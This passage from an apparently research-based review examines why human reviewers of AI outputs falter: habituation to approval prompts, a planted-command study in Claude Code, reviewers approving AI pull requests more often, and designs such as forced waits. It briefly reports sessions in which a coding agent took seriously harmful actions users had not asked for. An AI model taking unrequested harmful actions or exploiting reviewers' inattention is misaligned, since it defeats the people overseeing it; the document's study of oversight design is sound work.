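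Predicted outcomes also seem to have made people follow correct advice more often, about 84% of the time instead of 80%. The two changes cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed at about 66%. In signal detection terms, calculated from the group averages, *c* rose from about 0.57 to 0.77, meaning people were more ready to accept advice, and d′ fell from about 0.53 to 0.43.

Jakubik and colleagues attribute the pattern to a dislike of losses, but they inferred this from people's choices. Participants had nothing to lose, since the loans were not real and each correct decision earned four cents. A predicted loss is also a legitimate reason to refuse a loan if the prediction is good. The AI's accuracy was about 85% in general but only two-thirds on the 12 applications, so people who relied on its forecasts were using reasonable evidence that the researchers had made less reliable.

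### Vivid images

Pictures can arouse feelings quickly, and a study of loan approvals, which did not involve AI, seems to show that those feelings can outweigh financial data. In *The Role of Emotions and Imagery in Financial Decision-Making*, Hamelin, Ferm and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people with business training loan applications from 14 invented companies. Each application included financial figures and an irrelevant picture meant to arouse an emotion such as joy, sadness or disgust. The researchers tracked participants' eye movements, facial expressions and skin conductance, then asked how willing they were to approve each loan. They concluded that the feelings took precedence over the financial data.

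The ratings do not support such a strong conclusion, because the financial figures seem to have mattered more than the pictures. The three companies with the most positive pictures did receive high ratings, but all three had the same financial figures. Two other companies also had those figures, including one whose picture was chosen to disgust. Averaged over men and women, these five companies had the five highest ratings of the 14.

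Some evidence suggests that feeling mattered as well. People who spent more of their viewing time showing positive expressions gave higher ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for the company's finances. This link was clear among men but not women. However, expressions and finances together explained less than 5% of the variation in ratings. People may also have smiled at an application because they had already decided to approve it.

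In a second study, 320 people with a business degree or a business job each saw one application, with either a joyful or a sad picture. The picture made no significant overall difference to their willingness to approve the loan (*p* = 0.788). Men were slightly more willing with the joyful picture than with the sad one (4.8 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), and women were slightly less willing (4.0 against 4.4). The picture's effect differed significantly between men and women, but the main comparison Hamelin and colleagues report is between men and women who saw the joyful picture. That doesn't test whether the joyful picture made men more willing than the sad one.

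A decorative picture on an approval screen is irrelevant to the decision, so removing it takes away nothing the reviewer needs. Sometimes, though, the picture is what the reviewer must judge, as when a moderator checks an AI's decision to leave a violent photograph online. The moderator's shock is then partly a response to the evidence, and blurring the photograph may hide details the moderator needs.

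### The label "made by AI"

A reviewer may react to an output before reading it, just from knowing that an AI produced it. In the sorting test by Fietta and colleagues, most people were slower to pair AI with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, which hints at an immediate dislike. In a study by Kloft and colleagues, participants expected a non-existent AI to help them, even after reading that it would worsen their performance. People may feel uneasy about AI in general and still expect it to be good at a particular task.

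Which reaction matters more may depend on the subject. In *A race to belief*, people choosing between AI and human informants leaned towards the AI for factual questions and the human for social ones. Sabour and colleagues found more harmful changes in the purchase problems than in the personal ones (49% and 32%). They suggest that people see an AI as more objective about money, but no one in their trial received advice from a person, so the difference may have come from the problems themselves.

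This preference is not necessarily a bias. If AI systems are more accurate than people on factual questions, the label is fair evidence of accuracy when a reviewer knows nothing else. It becomes much less useful once the reviewer can examine the output or has seen the system's record on similar work.

To test the label's effect, researchers could show developers the same code changes, some of them faulty, and randomly attribute each to an AI agent or a colleague. They could then compare rejections of faulty and sound code to see whether the label changed how readily developers rejected code overall (their criterion) or how well they told faulty code from sound code (their sensitivity). Either change could come from beliefs about what AI does badly rather than from an emotional reaction, so researchers would also have to record how developers felt when they saw the label, before they read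 the code.

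## How repeated approval weakens reviewers' attention

A developer who works with a coding agent may see the same kind of approval prompt dozens of times a day. The first prompt draws the developer's attention and perhaps causes some unease, but nothing bad follows. After many more, the developer barely looks at the prompts and clicks "approve" out of routine, so a word that caused alarm in the morning may go unnoticed by the afternoon. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated stimulus habituation.

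*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual theory of why responses weaken with repetition. In this theory, the brain forms a model of a stimulus the first time it appears and automatically compares similar stimuli with it later. A close match weakens the response, and a mismatch restores attention. The model fades with time, so the response should partly recover after a break. The weakened response is usually helpful, because most things that keep recurring without consequences are safe to ignore.

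Habituation, in which a developer notices the prompt less, differs slightly from habit, in which the prompt's appearance triggers the click. The two probably develop together, and experimenters can mistake one for the other. Vance and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which people ignored warnings less often in risky situations when the option buttons changed position at random. The experimenters attributed this to reduced habituation, but moving the buttons could equally have interrupted a habitual click.

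### Looking less at familiar warnings

Much of the evidence comes from studies of computer security warnings by Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and their collaborators. Several of these use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain as a sign of neural activity. One of these, *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (2014), found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply as people saw the same warnings again. Activity also dropped for repeated images of ordinary software, but by less.

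The researchers concluded that people ignore warnings because of how the brain works, not because they are lazy or careless. The scans alone can't establish that, because someone who deliberately stopped bothering with warnings would probably also show less activity in visual areas.

Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people over five consecutive days. Each day, participants lay in a scanner and saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 40 security warnings that each appeared four times. Participants rated how severe each warning was. The researchers also included new images of software every day to separate habituation from general tiredness.

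An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average number per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Participants made an average of 0.37 more fixations on a warning's first appearance each day than on its last appearance the day before, but this recovery was too small to stop the decline over the week.

Fewer fixations don't necessarily mean worse decisions, since people need less time to recognise a warning they have already read. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier account of this experiment, that they measured attention and not behaviour. Participants had nothing to approve or refuse, and few people outside the experiment see hundreds of warnings in half an hour.

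### Three weeks of app permissions

The second experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* measured students' decisions about app permissions. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students chose three apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and had used a quiz to check that they knew the list. The researchers secretly ran the store and made up the requests, so no app could do these things.

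Students saw fewer than five of these permission screens a day on average. At the start, they refused 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose screen always looked the same refused 55%. In the statistical model for this group, each extra screen lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%. A typical student saw about 70 screens, enough to cut the odds to less than a fifth of their starting level.

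A break seemed to help. When a risky request came after a day or more without any, the odds of refusing it roughly doubled. This evidence is weaker because the result passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the expected direction.

Students may also have learned that nothing happened when they broke the rule. The instructions warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps, but no phone was harmed, and refusing an app meant finding another. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect and accept that it may have contributed. It differs from habituation because a student could read the whole screen, remember that earlier requests had been harmless and decide to install the app.

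The researchers analysed only the apps with forbidden permissions, so the results can't show whether students became more willing to accept any app or worse at telling risky apps from harmless ones.

### Warnings that change their appearance

If habituation depends on a match with something familiar, a warning that keeps changing, known as a polymorphic warning, should hold attention for longer. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) compared polymorphic and ordinary warnings in two experiments, one using fMRI and one tracking mouse movements. In both, people habituated substantially less to the polymorphic warnings. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) developed 12 variations. The four that held attention best were adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle and making it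 grow.

The five-day experiment used these four. Within a single day, people made about 0.31 fewer fixations each time an ordinary warning reappeared, and about 0.20 fewer each time a changing one did. Attention to the changing warnings therefore still declined, but about a third more slowly.

The field experiment found a larger benefit. Students who saw changing permission screens refused 87% of the forbidden apps at first and 76% after three weeks, while the other students' refusal rate fell to 55%. This difference is the best evidence that habituation affected decisions. Ignoring a warning was equally harmless in both groups, so if students had only been learning that the requests were harmless, refusal rates should have fallen by similar amounts in both.

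However, the changing screens were also more eye-catching, and half the variations were animated. An unchanging screen with a red background and an animation might have worked nearly as well for three weeks. A third group that always saw the same eye-catching screen would have shown how much of the benefit came from changing the screen. The changing screens may also have led people to refuse more harmless apps, as the red warning did in the earlier example.

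### When routine prompts dull a rare warning

A coding agent's prompts differ from the warnings in these experiments because each one shows a new command. The developer in the earlier example may have approved a hundred prompts without seeing one that deletes a folder, so they can't be habituated to that command itself. They may still pay less attention to it because every prompt appears in the same box.

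In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), people saw a frequent notification unrelated to security and then a single security warning. Their habituation to the notification carried over to the warning, so they paid it less attention and were less likely to obey it. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and the researchers attribute it to this similarity, not to fatigue. A later journal article with the same main title (2025) reports two field experiments and one fMRI experiment. It concludes that designers can reduce the carry-over by making warnings look different from notifications or require a different response. It also suggests that carry-over can occur even when people can consciously tell the two apart.

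People also carry decisions from one setting to another. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a 2008 study in which people who recognised a warning from a website they trusted were less likely to read a similar warning on another site. They may have been habituated, or they may have remembered that the first warning was a false alarm and wrongly assumed the second was too.

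Of these errors, missing a change inside a familiar dialog box is most like approving a dangerous command. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment that showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

Hospital staff call a related problem alert fatigue. Prescribing software may warn a doctor about a drug combination that the patient has taken safely for years. The doctor is right to override that alert, so a doctor who overrides most alerts may be using good judgement or may have stopped reading them.

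### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of approval prompts, using 1,053 professional testers whom the company hired through a research vendor. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published the study to support a change it announced in August, when it said an automated check would replace most of the agent's approval prompts for many users.

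The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the command.

The dangerous command was refused by 143 testers, or 13.6%, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

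This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the command's position. If it did not, people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing the command, and they might have approved it whenever it appeared. Anthropic also does not report how many testers were in the later group, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

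Even if repetition within the session caused the whole drop, it would account for only about 4% of the wrong approvals. If testers had refused at the early rate of 17% throughout, about 179 of them would have caught the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Repetition could have had a larger effect if years of similar boxes had already habituated testers before they arrived, or if their attention fell over the first few prompts, before the early measurements.

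The testers also had little reason to check. They were not working on their own code, so a destructive command could not harm anything they cared about, and *L* in the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile was close to zero. Reading prompts also took time away from the task. Knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful, but perhaps only about the coding. Developers might catch more when their own files are at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, so an independent repeat would be useful, though the company's counts may still be accurate.

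Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This suggests that the problem extends beyond paid testers. But flagged sessions are unusual by design, and the figure does not show how many harmful actions users refused.

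Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands either, so the study can't separate changes in sensitivity from changes in criterion. If testers refused 3% of safe commands throughout a session while their refusals of the dangerous command fell from 17% to 5%, d′ would fall from 0.93 to 0.24, so they would have nearly lost the ability to tell the two apart. If refusals of safe commands instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ would stay at 0.93 and *c* would rise from 1.42 to 2.11, so testers would distinguish the commands as well as before but be much more willing to approve them. Habituation to the prompt might produce the first pattern, because people can't distinguish commands they haven't read. Growing confidence that commands are safe might produce the second.

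Reviewers could reasonably become somewhat more confident after 50 harmless commands, but such a run is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If five commands in 1,000 are dangerous, there is a 78% chance that a run of 50 contains none, so most reviewers would have seen only harmless ones. The run is even compatible with almost 6% of commands being dangerous. Trust based on a good record also doesn't explain why someone would read a clearly dangerous command and approve it. Most of these testers probably either did not read the command or did not care what it would do to a test environment.

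### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many users click through without reviewing each command. This is weak evidence, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. If five in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all commands, and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%. A user who approved 97% would reject 30 in 1,000, including at least 25 safe ones, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether they would catch any of the dangerous ones.

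The planted command doesn't have this problem, because the correct answer is known. Despite its limitations, it is the main evidence for the claim that people miss dangerous commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. They may examine plans more carefully, because plans appear less often and differ more from one another, which should slow habituation. Plans are also probably easier to read, and a bad one can waste an afternoon, so developers have good reason to check them. But plans may also need correcting more often than commands, since a developer can reject one for poor design or for leaving something out. Unless we know how many plans deserved rejection, the rejection rate doesn't show that users examine them more carefully.

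Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Habituation is unlikely to explain this, because changing a setting is a deliberate choice by people who have noticed the prompts and want to be rid of them.

### Seven months of code review

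Reviewing finished code takes longer than approving a command, and it leaves a record. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used these records to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (sets of changes submitted to a project for approval) from AI coding agents. The reviewers completed 11,429 reviews in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub over about seven months in 2025.

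Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience with agents' pull requests, from first reviews to latest.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the changes | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comparing the first and second halves of each reviewer's record gives a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) approved more often over time, and 28% approved less often. Even at the end, reviewers withheld approval more often than they gave it, so most of them were not approving everything.

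Over the same months, approval of agents' pull requests rose while approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, so smaller submissions do not explain the rise.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, a growing workload, and habituation. They favour habituation because comments fell by 22%. They expect reviewers with justified trust to approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. That expectation seems wrong, since justified trust also reduces checking. Yu and colleagues accept that some reduction in effort may be rational, but consider this one too large.

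The fall in comments is also a poor measure of effort. Reviewers often comment to explain what is wrong, so they will write fewer comments if they find fewer faults. The share of reviews that did not approve the changes fell from 72.1% to 57.6%. If reviewers commented only in those reviews, and as much as before in each, comments per review would have fallen by 20% with no loss of attention. Some approvals come with comments, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it could explain much of the 22% fall. Reviewers whose approval rates hardly changed did not write fewer comments, which also suggests that comments fell because reviewers approved more often, not because everyone was reading less.

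The median wait between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but nearly all of that wait could be time in a queue. The data don't show how long anyone spent reading, so they don't settle whether reviewers' attention weakened.

The biggest gap, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they had no measure of code quality. All four main agents received updates in 2025, so their code may have improved. The researchers tried to account for this by estimating the effects of experience and calendar date separately for each reviewer, and found that experience mattered more. But experience grows over time, and half of the reviewers had done about 17 reviews or fewer, too few to separate the two effects reliably. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, in which case the submissions would improve with experience even if the agent did not.

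The study establishes that reviewers became more willing to approve agents' work, but not that they became worse at reviewing it. Faults found later in the approved code would help to show whether reviewers had grown careless or their trust was justified. If they had grown careless, code they approved late in the period should contain more faults than code they approved early.

### Whether alarm fades too

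None of these studies measured what people felt when a prompt appeared. The closest evidence comes from the five-day fMRI experiment, where activity in the insula declined from day to day. The insula often responds when people are afraid or aroused, so the decline could mean that the warnings became less alarming. But the insula also responds during many tasks that involve attention and little emotion, so the scans alone can't show that people felt less alarm.

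The field experiment offers weak evidence to the contrary. After three weeks, the students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at an average of 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. They still disliked the idea of an app that could delete their photos, although many had been accepting such apps. This suggests that they had stopped noticing the requests or expecting consequences, rather than stopped worrying about the permissions. However, the survey named each permission and asked students to think about it, and a person can firmly believe something is dangerous yet feel nothing when it appears on a familiar screen. There was also no first-week rating for comparison.

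Zajonc claimed that people come to like things they have seen often. If so, a developer who sees the approval box repeatedly could start to feel at ease with it. That feeling would encourage approval, whereas ordinary habituation only removes an obstacle to it. The security-warning experiments did not test whether people came to like the warnings.

To find out whether alarm fades with repeated approval, researchers could have developers approve 50 harmless commands, then show them a dangerous one and record their reactions with electrodes on the face. Half of the developers would have to type the name of the affected folder before deciding, which would make them read at least that part of the command. If this group reacted as strongly as people seeing their first prompt, repetition had weakened their attention but not their alarm. If they typed the name correctly but hardly reacted, their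 alarm had probably weakened.

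## Whether delays and the timing of AI advice improve judgement

If a developer approves a dangerous command within a second, an obvious remedy is to slow the decision down. Designers can do this in several ways, each of which changes a different part of the decision.

A forced wait stops the person from acting, for example by disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds. Allowing more time removes a deadline, but the person can still click at once. Judging first means giving an answer before seeing the AI's. With advice on request, the person sees the AI's answer only if they ask for it.

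What is on the screen during a wait also matters. If the AI's answer appears only when the wait ends, people can spend the time on the problem itself. If the answer is already visible, they can examine it or just wait for the button to work. An approval prompt normally has to show the command during the wait, because the developer has to judge that command.

### A wait, a first guess and a button

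Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these changes in *To Trust or to Think*. They thought that people rarely examine each AI suggestion and instead adopt a general rule about whether to follow the AI. To interrupt this habit, they borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine. These are steps, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, that make people think at the moment of decision.

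Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing another one. An attentive person could catch this error by comparing the AI's list with the photograph.

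In the wait condition, participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. In the update condition, they made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the on-demand condition, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Another condition had no AI.

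The researchers recruited 260 people online and analysed data from 199. Most of those excluded (49) had kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Each person used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
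| Right ingredient and replacement, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient and replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its advice immediately. Overall accuracy did not improve, apparently because people did worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that on those questions they found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with the forcing designs. The 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and the five-point loss on the rest almost cancel out. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy by about four points, though the five-point loss is a rough estimate.

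The experiment doesn't show that waiting helps by itself. Results for the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but only about 44 people used each one, so the experiment could have failed to detect that the wait was useless and the other two designs were better. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own answer during the 30-second wait and then compare it with the AI's. If people did this, the wait indirectly got them to judge first.

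According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support this only weakly. On five-point scales, people found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but they did not trust them significantly less (3.72 against 3.91) or want to use them significantly less (3.62 against 3.78). The stronger evidence is that people who trusted or liked a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. But this correlation may arise partly because people who noticed the AI's mistakes had good reason to trust it less.

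Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct choices from 2% to 11% in the higher half. In the lower half, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing designs mostly benefit people who already like to think. However, both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. Only the higher half trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice.

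These results fit the saved-effort explanation best, because people who had to do some of the work made fewer mistakes. The researchers did not measure how the suggestions made people feel.

### Slow algorithms and slow answers

Buçinca and colleagues based their wait on *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), which reported that people could judge an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded more slowly. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes online and in-person studies that used simple visual recognition tasks. People followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less" when the algorithms were slower.

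The wait seems to have helped people tell the two kinds of advice apart, since greater caution alone would have made them follow both less. In interviews, participants often said they used the time to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

Slowness can also affect trust directly. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when they were slow. The researchers explain that people see effort as a sign of quality in human predictions, because they think prediction is hard for humans, but not in algorithmic ones, because they think it is easy for algorithms. A reviewer who distrusted every slow answer would accept fewer outputs, whether right or wrong.

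With language models, a delay may have the opposite effect. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), the delay before an answer changed how people judged its quality, although every answer came from the same model. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) summarises laboratory evidence that people who waited two seconds for an answer to begin rated it as less thoughtful than people who waited nine or 20 seconds did. Delaying an answer to make reviewers more careful could therefore make a wrong answer seem more thoughtful.

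Chen, Zhu and Zheng used data from a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a question had come up before, the site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of a new one that appeared gradually. The researchers found 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters also called them incorrect more often when they appeared all at once.

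Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones did not receive detectably more votes. Across 324,029 conversations, the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. These votes measure preference, so they don't show whether people caught more errors. They also don't show whether gradual text seemed to reflect more work or was just easier to follow.

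Each doubling of the first wait made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question. Asking another question is one way to check an answer, so a slow system may discourage checking. A designer who wants a pause should put it just before the reviewer approves the output, where it doesn't delay requests for more information.

### More time with the answer in view

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an answer one has already seen. Participants could see the AI's answer from the start, which is closer to how an approval prompt works.

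In one experiment, 47 people recruited online predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using facts such as past failures and weekly study time. Participants first practised on 15 students, then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen. Each decision lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early, so more time also meant a longer forced wait.

The researchers reversed correct predictions for eight of the 36 students, choosing cases that participants should have been able to judge for themselves. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25. The estimated effect of time is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points for each extra second. For the other 28 students, participants disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had, so extra time did not make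 them more likely to disagree with predictions in general.

Those 28 predictions also show a limit to how much extra time can help. The AI's displayed predictions were right for only 58% of the 36 students, so about seven of the 28 were wrong without any interference. Even if participants had disagreed with the AI only when it was wrong, they would have caught only about three of the seven. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that participants knew no more than the AI about these cases, in which case extra time would not have given them the knowledge to correct it.

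The researchers describe anchoring with a version of Bayes' rule, in which a person multiplies three sets of odds for one answer over another:

final odds = (odds from the facts)^*α* × (odds from the AI's answer)^*β* × (prior odds)^*γ*

Every exponent is 1 for an unbiased person, but an anchored person has a *β* above 1, which gives the AI's answer too much weight. Suppose both results seemed equally likely beforehand, the facts favour "fail" by 4 to 1, and an AI that is right 75% of the time predicts "pass". The AI's answer favours "pass" by 3 to 1, so an unbiased person still favours "fail" by 4 to 3. A person with a *β* of 2 treats the AI's answer as favouring "pass" by 9 to 1, and so favours "pass" by 9 to 4 overall.

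The experiment measured only how often people agreed with the AI, so it can't show that *β* was too high. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions to match. At that accuracy, the odds that the AI is right are about 5.7 to 1, so even an unbiased person would accept its answer over facts that favour a different answer by 4 to 1. Some participants may have accepted false predictions because they reasonably believed a misleading figure. With more time, they could have gathered stronger evidence against those predictions.

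Since time is limited, the researchers then tried giving people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and ten when it was high. Overall performance was about the same as when the time was divided in other ways. When participants also saw the AI's confidence, they were better at rejecting wrong predictions made with low confidence. The obvious weakness is that people have the least time to catch mistakes made with high confidence, so the paper recommends some minimum time for every case.

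### A first answer, with and without a deadline

Removing a deadline may improve judgement more than adding a wait, especially for people who see the AI's answer first. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but worse one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20%. The researchers counted it as overreliance when a person gave the AI's answer and that answer was not the best.

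In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per alien and turned red when those 60 seconds ran out, but they could keep working. The accuracy scores below give half credit for an acceptable medicine.

| | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Accuracy score, no timer | Accuracy score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer |
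|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | 41% | 59% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |

Without a timer, it made no significant difference whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. With a timer, people who saw the AI's answer first overrelied on it significantly more. Their accuracy was still similar because the AI was often right, and they were 14 seconds faster per alien. An emergency department might accept more overreliance in exchange for speed on minor decisions, but not on an irreversible one.

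An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, alternated between timed and untimed periods. Overreliance did not rise significantly when people saw the AI's answer first (*p* = 0.13). People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, which may explain this result. If reviewers behave the same way, relaxing a deadline may not be enough to slow them down.

Swaroop and colleagues also describe work by Cao and co-authors in which everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving people less time for their first answer did not consistently change how much they relied on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. This is hard to reconcile with Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment. People also answered first in that experiment, but a time limit made them more likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice.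 The tasks differed, and people may have felt rushed at different points. A rushed person could keep their first answer or take the AI's, depending on which was easier.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer may also help some people much more than others. In an exploratory analysis of people solving hard puzzles under time pressure, those who often overrelied on the AI scored about 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the AI's answer first. Those who seldom overrelied were no more accurate when they answered first. A separate experiment would have to confirm this difference before a system used it to decide who must answer first.

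Showing advice only some of the time could increase overreliance. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, one group received advice before answering some puzzles, after answering others and not at all on the rest, in random order. Without a timer, this group overrelied on advice shown before answering more than people who always received it then. Swaroop and colleagues interpret this as a scarcity effect, in which people give more weight to advice they see less often. Participants could not choose when to see the advice, so people who ask for it may behave differently, but a reviewer who consults an AI only on difficult cases may be especially ready to believe it.

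Judging before seeing the AI's advice suits a radiologist, who can read a scan before seeing the AI's score. It is less suited to checking finished work, because forming an independent answer can mean redoing the whole job. The graders in the workshops by Faas and colleagues did this and found it inefficient. When an agent proposes a command, the reviewer may have no separate question to answer first, though a developer could say which folders are safe to remove before seeing what the agent wants to delete.

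### When a longer decision helps

The drift-diffusion model introduced earlier can show why extra time helps in some cases but not others. In the model, a more cautious reviewer has a greater distance, *a*, between the boundaries. The table shows what happens to wrong approvals when *a* doubles from 2 to 4. The times exclude reading and clicking.

| Reviewer of a bad output | Wrong approvals, *a* = 2 | Wrong approvals, *a* = 4 | Average decision time |
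|---|---|---|---|
| Starts 70% of the way to approval, evidence points to rejection (*v* = −0.5) | 48% | 29% | 0.9 to 3.3 seconds |
| Starts in the middle but reads the evidence too favourably (*v* = −0.04) | 48% | 46% | 1.0 to 4.0 seconds |
| Starts 70% of the way to approval, has no useful evidence (*v* = 0) | 70% | 70% | 0.8 to 3.4 seconds |

A reviewer who starts out leaning towards approval but reads the evidence fairly benefits from more caution. Someone who interprets everything too favourably hardly benefits, because they interpret the extra evidence too favourably as well. A reviewer with no useful evidence approves 70% of bad outputs however long they take. This would apply to a developer who can't see what is in the folder a command will delete.

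These numbers illustrate the model and don't come from real reviewers. An enforced wait also may not make anyone more cautious. A developer who decides to approve after half a second can spend the rest of a ten-second wait watching the countdown or reading something else. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study could not leave a question early, yet only 15 of 47 said they had frequently used all the time available. If a countdown appeared with every prompt, developers might learn to switch windows until it finished, much as people learn to ignore familiar warnings.

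A developer who does keep thinking during a delay may use the time to find reasons for a decision they have already made. This could look like careful review, since the developer would be reading and could explain the approval afterwards. In the model, this developer would resemble the reviewer who reads the evidence too favourably.

### Longer engagement with language-model advice

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) found that designs that held people's attention longer did not reliably help them reject wrong advice without also rejecting right advice. Time spent on advice may therefore be a poor sign of careful judgement. They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again.

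One group saw plain advice, a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with the model's less certain words highlighted, and a fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. These changes affected how long people spent on the advice, although the researchers did not impose a wait. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice contradicted a person's first answer.

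| Version | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

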